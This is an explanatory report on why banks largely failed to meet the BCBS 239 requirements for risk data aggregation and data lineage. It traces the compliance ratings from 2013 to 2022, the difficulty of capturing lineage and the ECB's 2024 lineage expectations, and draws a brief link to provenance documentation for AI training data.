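# Why data lineage mandates fall short in banking, and what that implies for AI training data provenance

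## What is data lineage, and what did BCBS 239 ask of banks?

Data lineage is the record of where a piece of data came from and every movement and change it went through before its final use. Banks need these records because the figures their directors rely on, such as the total lent to one company, pass through many systems and people before reaching the board. In January 2013, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of central banks and bank supervisors that sets global banking standards, published 14 principles on how the largest banks should collect, combine and report their risk data. The document is known as BCBS 239, after its number in the Committee's series of publications. Supervisors are the public authorities that oversee banks, such as the European Central Bank (ECB) for the large banks of the euro area.

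### The problem of 2008

The Committee wrote the principles in response to the financial crisis that began in 2007. When a large financial firm looks likely to fail, every bank that deals with it wants to know how much it could lose. This is hard to work out because one of a bank's subsidiaries may have lent the firm money, another may have derivatives contracts with it and a third may own its bonds, and each may keep its books in a separate system. Collecting and combining risk data from across a bank to measure its total exposures is called risk data aggregation.

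In November 2008, supervisors asked twenty major financial firms to rate their own risk management. The Senior Supervisors Group, which brings together supervisors from several countries, reported the results in October 2009. Many firms could not add up their exposures to other financial institutions within hours. One firm could do it for a single large counterparty (the other side of a contract) within a day, but at times in autumn 2008 it needed figures on a dozen or more. Two-thirds of the firms said they only partly met the recommendation to produce such estimates within hours. The true position was probably worse, since the supervisors found that firms overall had rated themselves more favourably than their supervisors would, in some cases taking full credit for improvements they had only planned.

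The firms explained that years of mergers had left them with incompatible systems and that staff compiled much of the data by hand. Some trades never entered the main exposure model, although they made up a disproportionate share of the measured exposure.

In his 2012 speech *Towards a common financial language*, Haldane, the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, said that some firms took weeks to aggregate exposures across their balance sheets, and even the best-run took several hours or days. Lehman Brothers, the US investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, had $800 billion of derivatives exposures with thousands of counterparties. Those counterparties took "quite some time" to calculate their total exposure to Lehman, according to Money and Banking's *Managing Risk and Complexity* (2017).

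Some of the totals were also wrong, and a director who sees only a total cannot tell what is missing from it. Haldane recounts that Lehman mistakenly left a $6 billion commercial property exposure out of its figures, so its board received seriously inaccurate reports in the months before the failure. From mid-2007, several of Lehman's business lines had breached their own risk limits, yet the firm's total still appeared to be within bounds.

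Supervisors could not get what they needed from the banks' existing reports either. According to a Financial Stability Board presentation, the Senior Supervisors Group began to collect the data directly, asking 19 institutions for their top 20 counterparties of each type. The problem continued after the crisis. The New York Fed's *Senior Supervisors Group Issues Progress Report on Counterparty Risk Reporting* (2014) reported that some firms had met supervisors' expectations but that practice overall still fell short.

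### Following one figure from branch to board

The provenance of a piece of data is its origin, meaning who made it, how they obtained it and on what terms. Lineage covers both that origin and the path the data took afterwards. In an invented example, a euro-area bank's Warsaw branch has lent money to a Polish manufacturer, which belongs to an international group that also borrows from the bank's subsidiaries. The bank's board reads in its quarterly risk report that exposure to the whole group is €70 million.

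| Step | What happens | Figure | What the bank must record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | A clerk types the loan balance into the branch system | 43 million zloty | The borrower and contract, who entered the balance and when, and which system and field hold it |
| Conversion | A program converts the balance at 4.30 zloty to the euro | €10.0 million | The original amount, the rate, its source and date, and the version of the program |
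| Adjustment | An analyst uses a spreadsheet to subtract a repayment that arrived after the branch's cut-off time | €8.5 million | The old and new values, the reason, the evidence, the analyst's name and the name of whoever approved the change |
| Merging | The group's risk system adds €61.5 million from other subsidiaries | €70.0 million | Each entity and balance in the sum, any known omissions, and the rule for deciding which borrowers belong together |
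| Reporting | The risk department prints the total in the board report | €70 million | The date of the data, the version of the report, any rounding, and a link back to the merged figure |

The provenance of the Warsaw balance is a loan contract and a clerk's entry on a certain day. This accounts for only a small part of the printed number, and it does not explain why a €10 million balance went into the total as €8.5 million. The third row of the table explains the change. If the analyst typed over the old value and left no note, the trail stops at the spreadsheet, and nobody can later tell a late repayment from a typing error. In its *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024), the ECB expects controls where staff work around a system by hand, such as a check by a second person and an audit trail of changes, overrides and approvals, until the bank can move any step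 with a material effect on data quality into a controlled IT system.

Merging can also drop a loan from the total without any visible sign if one subsidiary has the borrower on file under another name. The board then gets a figure that is too low. With good lineage, a checker can list the balances that make up the €70 million and notice the missing loan. Lineage can also be traced forward, so someone who discovers that the exchange rate was wrong can find every report that used it. Other uses the ECB lists include judging whether a bank has put its data checks in the right places and finding the data for an unusual request.

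### The 14 principles

The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013) fall into four groups:

- Governance and infrastructure: governance (Principle 1); data architecture and IT infrastructure (2).
- Risk data aggregation: accuracy and integrity (3); completeness (4); timeliness (5); adaptability (6).
- Risk reporting: accuracy of reports (7); comprehensiveness (8); clarity and usefulness (9); frequency (10); distribution (11).
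- Supervision: review (12); remedial action (13); cooperation between home and host supervisors (14).

The first eleven principles are for banks and the last three are for their supervisors. Banks should meet all eleven at the same time. The Committee allowed trade-offs only in exceptional circumstances, such as an urgent request about an unfamiliar risk.

Principle 1 makes the board and senior management responsible for approving the bank's risk data framework and giving it enough money and staff. The bank must fully document its data aggregation and reporting, and people independent of the process must validate them. Senior managers must also understand what prevents full aggregation, such as subsidiaries left out of the figures, reliance on manual work or laws against sharing data across borders. Before a material acquisition, the board must explicitly consider how it would affect the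 bank's ability to aggregate data. This requirement directly addresses the problem of earlier mergers that had left banks with incompatible systems.

Under Principle 2, a bank needs data definitions and an architecture that work across the whole group, in a crisis as well as in normal times. These include metadata (information about the data itself) and single identifiers or consistent names for legal entities, counterparties, customers and accounts. In the Warsaw example, such identifiers let the risk system recognise one borrower in several sets of books. A bank may run several data models if it has robust automated procedures for reconciling them. Named owners in the business and in IT are responsible for controls over the data throughout its life.

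Principle 3, on accuracy, says that a bank's controls over risk data should be as strong as those over its accounting data, and that aggregation should be largely automated. Banks may still use spreadsheets if they have effective safeguards. A bank should reconcile its risk data with the sources, keep a dictionary of the concepts it uses and work towards one authoritative source for each type of risk. Supervisors expect it to document and explain every aggregation process, whether manual or automated. For each manual workaround, they also expect it to explain why the workaround is appropriate, how much the accuracy of the result depends on it and what the bank will do to reduce the effect.

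Under Principle 4, completeness means that a bank captures all material risk data across the group, including off-balance-sheet exposures, and can sort it by business line, legal entity, asset type, industry and region. A bank may leave information out as immaterial only if it would not have changed a decision, and it must explain any exceptions.

Principle 6, on adaptability, covers unplanned requests for risk data. For example, the Committee says a bank should be able to quickly total its credit exposures to a given list of countries on a given date. The bank should also be able to "drill down" from a summary figure to the detail beneath it. Supervisors may test this under Principle 12 by asking for information at short notice.

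The first deadline was January 2016, for banks that the Financial Stability Board had identified in November 2011 or November 2012 as global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), meaning that their failure would endanger the world financial system. Banks added to the list later had three years from their designation. The Basel Committee strongly suggested that national supervisors give the same three years to banks of domestic systemic importance. It warned from the start that banks might move more slowly as memories of the crisis faded, because IT and data projects are expensive and may bring benefits only in the long term.

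### Did the 2013 text require lineage?

The 2013 text of BCBS 239 implies a need for data lineage, though it never uses the words "lineage" or "provenance". The need comes mainly from Principle 3, which calls on banks to explain all their aggregation processes, including manual steps. A bank cannot do this without some record of what each step did to the data. Principle 1 also calls for full documentation and independent validation, Principle 2 for metadata and data owners, and Principle 6 for the ability to drill down from a total to its parts, which is possible only if the links between them are kept.

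It is much less clear how detailed the record has to be. The Committee defined reconciliation as comparing items or outcomes and explaining the differences. A bank could compare its total for corporate loans with the total in its accounts, explain the difference and claim to have reconciled them, without being able to follow any single loan through its systems. Similarly, a bank with a general diagram of which system feeds which could say that it had documented its processes. Both readings are defensible under the 2013 wording, but neither would help a director with the question about the €8.5 million.

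Supervisors later closed some of that gap. The ECB's review of 25 banks, launched in 2016, included a "data lineage" exercise for credit risk, and its 2024 guide calls for lineage that follows individual data fields. The Basel Committee's 2026 newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, treats lineage as a component of BCBS 239 and defines it as the traceability of data from its origin to its final use. The lineage mandate in banking therefore depends partly on how supervisors interpret BCBS 239, and their interpretation became more demanding after the first deadline.

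### Where the principles bind

The Basel Committee cannot compel banks to act, because its decisions have no legal force. It relies on its members' commitments, which include putting its standards into their own law (Basel Committee, 2018). However, the Committee classifies BCBS 239 as a guideline, a separate category in its charter that generally supplements the standards. According to a footnote in the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), some jurisdictions never made the principles part of their national framework and so do not strictly require compliance.

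In the euro area, the obligation is indirect. An EU directive requires banks to have robust governance and effective processes for managing and reporting risk, and each country has put that into national law. The ECB applies those laws and uses BCBS 239 as a benchmark of best practice. National rules differ in how specific they are. Spain's central bank has a circular with a passage on data aggregation and risk reporting, while the ECB's list for Austria cites the banking act and a general regulation on risk management. Under Principle 13, penalties can include extra capital requirements and limits on a bank's growth, but a supervisor can impose them only if its own law gives it the power to do so.

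### From bank data to training data

Some laws now require AI developers to document their training data, the text, images, code and other material from which an AI model learns. Dataset documentation describes a dataset's sources, contents, processing and terms of use. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have the most to document. Banks began a similar task several years earlier, under close supervision, and by 2022 only two of the 31 global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) that supervisors assessed complied fully with every BCBS 239 principle. Whether that counts as failure is open to dispute. If it does, the lesson for AI depends on why banks struggled. Tracing data may be hard for any large organisation, or the cause may have been old systems, mergers and weak enforcement, which AI developers may not share.

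## How far did banks get in ten years?

In June 2022, supervisors found only two of 31 banks fully compliant with BCBS 239, more than six years after the deadline for nearly all of them. They also found that most banks were largely or fully compliant across the principles. Both findings appear in the Basel Committee's seventh progress report on BCBS 239, published in November 2023. Those who call BCBS 239 a failure and those who disagree both rely largely on these seven reports.

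### The rating scale and the seven reports

Each bank receives a rating from 1 to 4 on each principle:

- 4, fully compliant: the bank achieves the objective of the principle with the systems and processes it already has.
- 3, largely compliant: the bank needs only minor actions to comply fully.
- 2, materially non-compliant: the bank needs significant actions.
- 1: the bank has not implemented the principle.

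A bank counts as fully compliant overall only if it has a 4 on all eleven principles, so a bank with ten 4s and one 3 is left out of the headline count, as is a bank with eleven 2s. In its 2014 questionnaire, the Basel Committee also expected banks to rate themselves below 4 on a principle if they fell short on any one of its requirements.

Banks rated themselves for the first three reports, and supervisors rated them from March 2017 onwards. Deloitte wrote in Mondaq's *BCBS 239* (2018) that the supervisor in each bank's home country marked it against benchmark questions, and that the Committee then normalised and collated the results.

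| Report | Period rated | Who gave the ratings | Banks | Fully compliant with every principle | When banks expected to comply fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 2013 | Banks | 30 | 0 | 20 by January 2016, 10 later |
| January 2015 | 2014 | Banks | 31 (results compare 30) | 0 | 16 by January 2016, 14 later |
| December 2015 | 2015 | Banks | No count in the press release | No count in the press release | Some after January 2016 |
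| March 2017 | 2016 | Supervisors | 30 | 1 | 1 more by March 2017, 24 by the end of 2018, 4 later |
| June 2018 | 2017 | Supervisors | 30 | 3 | Not before the end of 2019, and in some cases 2021 |
| April 2020 | End of 2018 | Supervisors | 34 | 0 | 10 by 2019, 13 by 2020, 6 by 2021, 5 later |
| November 2023 | June 2022 | Supervisors | 31 | 2 | No dates published |

Most of these figures come from the Committee. The expected dates for March 2017 come from Digital Finance Analytics' *Basel Committee’s Adverse Assessment of G-SIBs Risk-Reporting Practices Is Credit Negative*, which relays a note by the rating agency Moody's. Those for June 2018 come from Deloitte's summary of what the Committee and the ECB had acknowledged about the larger programmes.

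### The banks' own ratings, 2013 to 2015

The 2013 questionnaire contained 87 detailed requirements. No bank gave itself a 4 on governance (Principle 1), data architecture and IT (2), accuracy (3), completeness (4) or the accuracy of reports (7). Data architecture had the lowest average rating, with 16 of the 30 banks calling themselves materially non-compliant. The Basel Committee reported that many banks were struggling to set up the basic governance and systems and were resorting to extensive manual workarounds instead.

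Some of these ratings were probably too generous. KPMG's *BCBS Issues Bank Progress Report on Effective Risk Data Aggregation* (2014) lists the weaknesses the Committee found in them. Many banks assessed only the group as a whole, not individual subsidiaries and business units. Many covered a few types of risk, such as credit and market risk, but skipped others, such as liquidity risk. A number considered only reports to the board and senior management. Very few explained what they counted as material or how much manual work they would tolerate, and a lenient standard for either could have raised a bank's rating.

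The Committee cut the 2014 questionnaire to 35 questions, covering the essential requirements and those on which banks had done badly. Average ratings barely moved, but 16 banks lowered their own rating on at least one principle. The number of banks rating themselves materially non-compliant on accuracy rose from 12 to 15. Some banks blamed delays to large IT projects. Several said they now understood better how many risks and legal entities the principles covered, so at least some of the downgrades came from a closer reading of the rules.

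Supervisors reviewed the 2014 answers and found them generally credible, but the Basel Committee did not ask supervisors to validate the ratings or check whether some banks had rated themselves more strictly than others. Six other large banks also took part and reported similar levels of compliance, though that group is too small to show whether size made a difference.

The 30 G-SIBs rated themselves on each of the eleven principles in 2014. Of the 330 ratings, 32 were 4s, 215 were 3s and 83 were 2s, so three-quarters were at least a 3 ("largely compliant") more than a year before the deadline. The 4s were concentrated in the easier parts of the standard, with 19 of the 32 given for the comprehensiveness of risk reports (Principle 8) and their distribution to the right people (Principle 11). There were still no 4s for data architecture, data accuracy or report accuracy.

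Banks tended to rate their reports higher than the data that went into them. Seven gave themselves a 4 for comprehensive reports but a 3 for complete data. The Committee questioned how reliable or useful the reports could be when the underlying data and processes still needed improvement.

Two weeks before the deadline, the Basel Committee said it expected some banks to miss it. In the same press release, for its *Third progress report on banks' adoption of risk data aggregation principles* (2015), the Committee recommended an independent evaluation of every bank's compliance in early 2016.

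### The supervisors' ratings, 2016 to 2022

When supervisors took over the ratings, they found that one of the 30 banks had complied fully by January 2016. The Basel Committee called overall compliance "unsatisfactory". According to Digital Finance Analytics, half of the banks were materially non-compliant with Principle 2, which covers data architecture and IT, or had not implemented it. More than half were largely or fully compliant with each of the other principles.

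Three banks were fully compliant at the end of 2017, the trade publication Risk.net reported in *Banks struggle with BCBS 239 implementation*, but the Basel Committee (2018) judged that most had made "at best, marginal progress" that year. Supervisors had found two dealers compliant in 2016 on the completeness of risk data and the distribution of reports, but rated them materially non-compliant in the following review, according to another Risk.net article, *Regulators bristle at slow progress on BCBS 239*.

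At the end of 2018, none of the 34 banks in the enlarged sample was fully compliant. Average ratings had generally risen on all the principles since the 2017 assessment, however, and no bank was rated 1 on any of them. Nine banks, about a quarter of the sample, were materially non-compliant with Principle 2, compared with half in the 2016 assessment. The typical bank had therefore improved, while all three of the top banks had lost their perfect scores.

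The Basel Committee attributed the downgrades in part to greater awareness, which had led to deeper analysis, and to the wider scope of banks' projects. Many banks had extended their BCBS 239 work from risk reports to financial reports, reports for regulators, and plans for rescuing or winding down the bank in a crisis. Some supervisors had also refined their expectations as they gained experience.

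These explanations fit the rising averages, since a real deterioration in banks' data would probably have pulled the averages down too. They are hard to test, because they come from the same supervisors who changed the ratings, and the Committee did not publish a re-rating of the old evidence using the new methods. If supervisors found faults that had been there all along, the 2017 count of three was too high. But if a bank lost its 4 because it had brought more of its data under the principles, it may have made progress despite the lower rating.

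By June 2022, two of 31 banks were fully compliant, and still no principle had been fully implemented by every bank. The average rating had fallen since the previous assessment on governance (Principle 1), timeliness (5) and the accuracy of reports (7). It had hardly changed on completeness (4), adaptability (6) and clarity (9). Governance ratings varied more than before, with more banks rated 4 but also more rated 2, and one that had dropped to 1. The number of banks rated 4 had fallen on timeliness, adaptability and the accuracy of reports.

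The Basel Committee suggested that supervisors in some countries had become more intrusive, for example by inspecting banks on site. It also pointed to weaknesses revealed during the pandemic and other shocks, including the collapse of the investment firm Archegos in 2021 and Russia's war against Ukraine. The second explanation does little to excuse the banks, because BCBS 239 was supposed to prepare them for such shocks. When regulators asked for detailed figures more often and at short notice, some banks had to go back to compiling reports by hand.

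One bank had mainly collected risk data as group-level totals, and realised during these events that it needed ready access to its exposures to individual counterparties. Banks had lacked the same information when Lehman failed. Another bank had upgraded its main system and could by then combine individual transactions from its subsidiaries at group level, a capability the Committee had wanted since 2013.

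### Forecasts and outcomes

Banks' expected compliance dates proved far too early each time. In 2013, 20 of the 30 banks expected to comply by January 2016, but only one did. A year later, 15 banks rated themselves materially non-compliant on data accuracy, yet ten of them still expected to meet the deadline. The Basel Committee thought such dates might be "overly ambitious".

The forecasts were no more accurate after supervisors took over the ratings. According to A-Team Insight's *BCBS says bank compliance with risk aggregation principles is unsatisfactory*, the Committee concluded in March 2017 that full compliance would generally take banks five or six years from January 2013, which implied completion in 2018 or early 2019. Going by the dates in that year's report, 26 of the 30 banks should have been fully compliant by the end of 2018, but none was.

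In April 2020, the Basel Committee published expected compliance dates for 34 banks, 29 of which were due to comply fully by the end of 2021. Four of the 34 were not in the next assessment. Even if all four were among the 29, at least 25 of the banks that supervisors rated in June 2022 should already have been fully compliant, but only two were. The comparison is somewhat ambiguous because the Committee headed its table "Expected date of full compliance", but wrote in the text that most banks expected to implement the principles "fully or in large part" by the end of 2020. On the looser wording, the forecast was much closer to what happened.

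Repeated misses of this size suggest that neither the banks nor their supervisors knew how much work remained. The work may also have kept growing, since a bank that extends its programme to more subsidiaries and more kinds of report takes longer to finish. In 2023, the Basel Committee gave this as one reason for the delays.

### Is "failure" the right word?

Only one of 30 banks fully complied with the Committee's standard by the January 2016 deadline, and more than six years later only two of 31 had.

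Some regulators asked for less than full compliance. In January 2014 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, proposed guidelines for the G-SIBs under its authority and, according to KPMG, expected those banks to be "largely compliant" by the beginning of 2016. By that standard most banks did reasonably well on most principles. Full compliance may also be unrealistic at any one date, because a bank has to reassess its position whenever it buys a competitor, enters a new business or changes its systems. The Basel Committee itself has described implementation as an ongoing process.

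Some of the eleven principles matter more than others. The Committee treats governance and data architecture as the foundation for the rest. A bank can earn a 4 on distribution by sending its reports promptly to the right directors, even if the totals in those reports leave out a subsidiary. Banks did best on the reporting principles and worst on data architecture, so counting every "largely compliant" rating as a pass makes their position look stronger than it was.

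In 2023 the Basel Committee also wrote of "the significant work remaining at most banks". This seems to conflict with a rating of 3, which by definition means that only minor actions remain. The statement and the ratings can both be true if most banks were rated 3 or 4 on most principles and 2 on one or two. The Committee published ratings by principle but not by bank, so outsiders cannot tell how many banks had this mix of ratings.

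The largest banks appear to have improved substantially between 2016 and the end of 2018, particularly on data architecture, and to have made patchy progress after that. They did not reach full compliance, and they missed every date they had given for it. Still, the ratings do not support the claim that BCBS 239 achieved nothing.

### Which banks the figures cover

The Committee said in April 2020 that its 2019 assessment, which rated banks as of the end of 2018, had covered 34 banks, but in November 2023 it put the number at 30. The earlier report lists four Chinese banks (Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, China Construction Bank, and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China) and the later one lists none, which accounts for the difference. Adding Toronto-Dominion Bank, which became a G-SIB in November 2019, brings the 2022 total to 31.

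The count for 2017 also changed, from 30 in the original report to 29 in the 2023 report. The same explanation fits, because Bank of China was the only Chinese bank among the G-SIBs designated in 2011 and 2012. Another figure, 33, comes from a graph in the 2020 report that leaves out banks newly designated in 2018 and 2019.

These differences make it risky to compare averages from different reports. Comparisons within the 2023 report are safer because its samples for 2019 and 2022 differ by a single bank, which could shift an average by less than a tenth of a point. Even that small a shift could matter for governance, where the Basel Committee described the fall as slight, although it attributed the fall to more 2s and to the bank that dropped to a 1.

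The reports list the banks in the sample but don't link ratings to named banks. Readers therefore can't tell whether the two fully compliant banks of 2022 were among the three of 2017, or whether the same few banks have stayed at a 2 on data architecture throughout. Outsiders also can't compare a bank's rating with its merger history, size or IT spending, which would be the obvious way to find out why some did better.

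A rating of 4 may also mean different things at different banks. The Basel Committee lets each bank define the scope of its own compliance, within limits, and supervisors adjust their expectations to the bank's size, business model and risks. For example, a supervisor may accept manual steps in a report on a slow-moving risk if the bank has good controls, but object to the same steps for a volatile risk. This flexibility is sensible, but it makes the ratings less precise.

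The ratings are also getting old, since they describe banks as they were in June 2022, before several years of further work. The Committee returned to the subject in a January 2026 newsletter.

### What the ratings say about lineage

No rating in the series measures data lineage on its own. Principles 1, 2, 3 and 6 each cover part of it along with many other things, so a bank's rating on any of them could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to tracing data. For instance, a supervisor could give a bank a 2 on data architecture because its subsidiaries use different customer codes, even if the bank can trace every figure within each subsidiary.

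The closest substitutes are in the January 2015 report, where the Basel Committee published the banks' own ratings on some individual requirements:

| Requirement | Materially non-compliant or worse, 2013 | Materially non-compliant or worse, 2014 | Fully compliant, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documenting how risk data is aggregated | 17 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 0 |
| Controls throughout the life of the data | 14 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 2 |
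| Shared classifications for data across the group | 20 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 0 |
| Data dictionary | 13 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 2 |
| Reconciling data with its sources | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 4 |

The requirement closest to lineage is documentation of the aggregation process, because a bank must write down how data becomes a total. More than half of the banks rated themselves materially non-compliant with it in both years, none rated itself fully compliant, and the distribution of ratings did not change. Banks rated themselves much higher on reconciliation, which checks totals but needs no such record. The ratings predate the deadline and cover documentation in general, which could be a written procedure with no trail for individual figures. They are still the best numerical evidence in the series that banks found it harder to explain the path of data than to check the result.

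The Basel Committee's later reports contain only remarks about lineage. In April 2020, the Committee listed lineage among the things banks had improved, along with data dictionaries and measures of data quality. In November 2023, it reported that several banks still lacked complete lineage, which made it harder for them to harmonise their systems and find defects in their data. Many banks were still working to complete it, and the Committee mentioned this work when discussing challenges that remained even for banks with better ratings. It did not say how many banks had finished, or how much of their data the finished lineage covered. The ECB's review examined lineage more directly.

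## Why is data lineage hard to build and keep current?

A bank can capture lineage by interviewing staff and mapping the path they describe for a figure, by using a program to read the code that moves the data, or by having its systems log each transformation as it runs. All three methods leave gaps, and a bank with old systems, spreadsheets and outside suppliers will probably need a mixture of them.

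### Three ways to capture lineage

Interviews can cover work that happens outside any system, such as an analyst's habit of correcting certain balances at month-end. But they rely on memory, and the lineage map they produce starts going out of date immediately. *Schema Lineage Extraction at Scale* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how documentation becomes outdated in large companies. Staff usually document data when they first collect it, but programs in several languages then rename, combine and restructure it, so the original description no longer fits. Anyone tracing a business figure then depends on sparse notes or on the few specialists who wrote the programs.

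Parsing does not rely on memory. A program reads the code and works out which columns feed which, including in code that rarely runs. But the code alone may not show where a column comes from, because SQL, the standard language for databases, lets a programmer request a column from two joined tables without stating which table holds it. *DOs and DONTs*, part of the documentation for the parsing tool SQLLineage, warns that column-level lineage "will not be 100% accurate" unless the user also supplies information about the tables. Without that information, the tool can only list the column's possible sources.

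Parsing also doesn't show which parts of the code ran. *OneProvenance* (Psallidas, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a procedure that loads a file of new sales and passes them to a second procedure along with a version number. If the number is 1, the second procedure multiplies each amount by a conversion rate before adding it to the sales history. Otherwise, it copies the amounts unchanged. Someone reading the code can tell that the sales history may depend on the conversion rates, but not whether a particular amount was converted. The Warsaw loan would appear as 43 million or 10 million depending on whether it was converted.

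Logging answers that question because it records what happened, but it omits any data flow that did not occur during the logged run. The course page *static vs dynamic lineage* gives the example of a program that writes to an error table only when it finds errors. If a run has no errors, its lineage lacks the link to that table.

Logging can also add substantial overhead, which Psallidas and colleagues measured at up to about 18 times with existing designs. Many tools treated each database query in isolation, so they lost the connection when one procedure called another, and they cluttered the record with backups and administrators' queries. The system that Psallidas and colleagues built for Microsoft groups related queries and filters out the clutter, which solves much of the problem inside a database. But the log in their example starts when a sales file arrives, so it doesn't record who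 made the file or how.

### What makes the path hard to follow

The Basel Committee's April 2020 report lists faults that supervisors had seen at the largest banks, several of which stemmed from mergers. Some banks had not finished their IT projects and were still running separate data warehouses and old systems. Many of these projects depended on one another, so one incomplete system could delay work elsewhere. At some banks, technical constraints kept head office from getting risk data promptly from foreign subsidiaries. Banks that bought or sold businesses did not always check how the deal would affect their critical data elements (the items that directly or significantly affect a key risk figure). A bank that connects an acquired system instead of replacing it typically has to add a translation step, which lengthens the data's path.

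Inconsistent codes and definitions also make lineage hard to build. Supervisors found that some banks used different codes for customers in different places, and some had no data dictionary for certain types of risk. Fields with the same name can be even more misleading than fields with different names. The ECB's *Feedback statement on responses to the public consultation*, which answers comments on the draft of its 2024 guide, warns that without common definitions, identically named fields may hold different information in different parts of a group. In *Bridging RDARR and credit risk models*, Di Maria, Frasca and Girardi (2026) give the example of "exposure amount", which can mean one figure under the capital rules and another under the accounting rules. Matching the two fields by name would produce lineage that looks complete but is wrong.

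Parsing and logging cannot capture most spreadsheets and manual overrides. According to the Basel Committee, some banks relied on manual work or staff-built tools for most of their routine risk reports, without an adequate audit trail. The ECB's *Report on the Thematic Review on effective risk data aggregation* (2018) describes large amounts of data on printed paper and in scans, PDFs, Word files and Excel notes. During the 2023 consultation, the European Association of Co-operative Banks asked to exclude spreadsheets that had no significant effect on the reports. The ECB refused because a bank cannot judge how much a workaround matters until it has documented it. This is reasonable, but it means a bank must first find all its spreadsheets, including the unimportant ones.

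When a bank outsources data processing, another company controls part of the data's path. The Basel Committee reported that banks were using third parties more to process data, and that some had trouble ensuring the results were accurate, complete and on time. Some had no service agreements covering this work. If the contract doesn't entitle the bank to the supplier's processing records, the bank may be unable to trace the data back past the file the supplier delivers.

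Finally, even a finished lineage record can become wrong when a bank's business or systems change. In 2020 the Committee said that changes in business and technology, including the move to cloud computing, had intensified, and that the resulting upgrades were complicating banks' BCBS 239 work. Some banks had no proper process for updating their reference data (shared lists such as customer and product codes) when the business changed. Even after replacing old systems, banks have to keep correcting their lineage as their systems change.

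The Committee gave these faults as examples and did not count how many banks had each one, so its report can't be used to rank the causes.

### The ECB's review of 25 banks

The ECB's Supervisory Board approved the review in October 2015, and it began in 2016. Eleven of the 25 banks were G-SIBs. The review covered credit, market, liquidity, counterparty, operational and interest rate risk. Supervisors worked mainly from documents and applied the same checks to every bank. Each bank described its capabilities, assessed its own progress against BCBS 239, listed the gaps and explained how it would fill them. Supervisors also considered the money available for that work.

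The ECB added two practical exercises. In the lineage exercise, it examined how each bank handled two credit risk data points from the original source through every process and application, including the controls. This was meant to help find the root causes of bad data across business lines and subsidiaries.

The other exercise was a fire drill, which tests whether a bank can produce specified data correctly by a deadline. The banks had to aggregate and report selected liquidity figures, and each bank's internal audit department or validation unit then checked the quality of the data. Some banks could not submit the group-level data quickly, and some subsidiaries could not produce their liquidity figures by the deadline. Some banks also could not show that they could aggregate data more often in a crisis.

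None of the 25 banks had fully implemented BCBS 239. The ECB did not publish a pass rate for the lineage exercise or identify the two data points, but several of its findings concern traceability:

- Some risk areas had no audit trail, so internal auditors could not reconstruct manual changes to the data.
- Some banks had not properly documented changes to definitions or manual adjustments, and nobody could trace them afterwards.
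- Banks had not identified all their manual processes, and even important and complex tasks were not sufficiently automated.
- Because of manual work, staff could not always trace a data problem back to its cause.
- Many errors appeared when banks reconciled their regulatory capital figures, because staff were moving data between systems by hand, then correcting, completing and converting it, often in Excel.

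The ECB concluded that, on the whole, there was "no proof of the accuracy or traceability of data". A few banks needed around 60 days after the reference date to produce reports on credit or interest rate risk, and around 30 days even in stress tests. In its 2024 guide, the ECB said many monthly risk reports had taken 40 or more working days, so at least one more month-end had passed before they were ready. It now considers that a bank cannot react in time if a monthly or quarterly report takes more than 20 working days.

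The review also found good practice. Some banks had fully automated part of their reporting, and some tracked their manual interventions and ranked them by complexity and importance. When these banks changed a figure, they logged the reason and the names of the people who had requested, made and approved the change. The €8.5 million in the Warsaw example had no such record, but some banks were evidently able to keep one for at least part of their data.

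Two data points are a small sample of a large bank's data, and much of the other evidence came from the banks' own descriptions. The ECB also attributed the weaknesses mainly to unclear responsibility for data quality, so the technical causes are only part of the explanation.

### What the ECB has asked for since 2024

In its May 2024 guide, the ECB asks for "complete and up-to-date" lineage at the level of data attributes, starting from data entry. This applies to a bank's key risk indicators and the critical data elements behind them. Each bank chooses its own key indicators, but they must include those that measure whether it is staying within the amount of risk its board has accepted.

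In the guide, Di Maria and colleagues distinguish data elements from data attributes. Their example is a table column headed "Exposure Amount". The €1,000,000 in one row is a data element, and the column's name, unit, format and business description are its attributes. Attribute-level lineage therefore maps how one field feeds another and does not require a separate map for every value.

For the Warsaw loan, system-level lineage would show that the branch system feeds the group risk system, which feeds the board report. Attribute-level lineage would show that the program multiplies the zloty balance field by a particular exchange rate field to fill the euro exposure field. It would also mark the spreadsheet as a manual step. To learn why an analyst took €1.5 million off the loan, the bank would still need the audit trail of manual changes, which the guide requests separately.

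In the feedback statement, the ECB says lineage documentation should describe each movement and transformation of the data, all the systems involved (including tools that staff built themselves) and any manual steps. For each step, it should also list the quality checks, the business owner of the data and the technical owner of the system.

The guide gives six uses for this information:

1. To judge whether the bank has enough data checks, and whether they are in the right places.
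2. To see how data definitions and classifications depend on one another.
3. To make sure that a field still meets the reporting definition after a system has loaded or transformed it.
4. To find the data needed for an unusual request.
5. To trace an error back to its source quickly.
6. To let validators, including external ones, follow the data.

The third and fifth uses show why the ECB wants field-level detail. A system diagram can narrow an error down to the group risk system, but that system may contain thousands of fields.

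### The industry's objections

The ECB received 308 comments on the draft guide between July and October 2023. Several banking associations, including the European Banking Federation (EBF), objected to the lineage requirement.

| Who objected | Objection or request | ECB's reply |
|---|---|---|
| EBF | Larger banks cannot keep complete, current lineage for all data, given hundreds of sources and reports with many connections between them. | The requirement covers only key indicators and their critical data elements. A bank's capabilities should match its size and complexity. |
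| EBF | Banks should keep an overview of their systems and build detailed lineage for existing data flows on request. | Building it on request takes time and effort, which a bank cannot spare in a crisis. |
| Co-operative banks, German Banking Industry Committee, DZ Bank | Banks should be able to continue documenting data flows at system level. | System-level lineage does not serve the purposes in the guide. |
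| EBF | Banks need a transitional period of several years to build an integrated data architecture. | Banks have known the principles since 2013, and the guide contains no new requirements. |
| Co-operative banks | The owner of a piece of data cannot manage its lineage alone. | The owner must ensure that the bank meets the requirement, but other departments may do the work. |

The ECB clarified the limits on scope in the final text but did not reduce the detail required. It rejected a request to delete "complete and up-to-date" and added an explicit statement that lineage should reach the attribute level. Some objectors had welcomed the draft's explicit mention of lineage, saying it removed ambiguities in the original BCBS 239 text.

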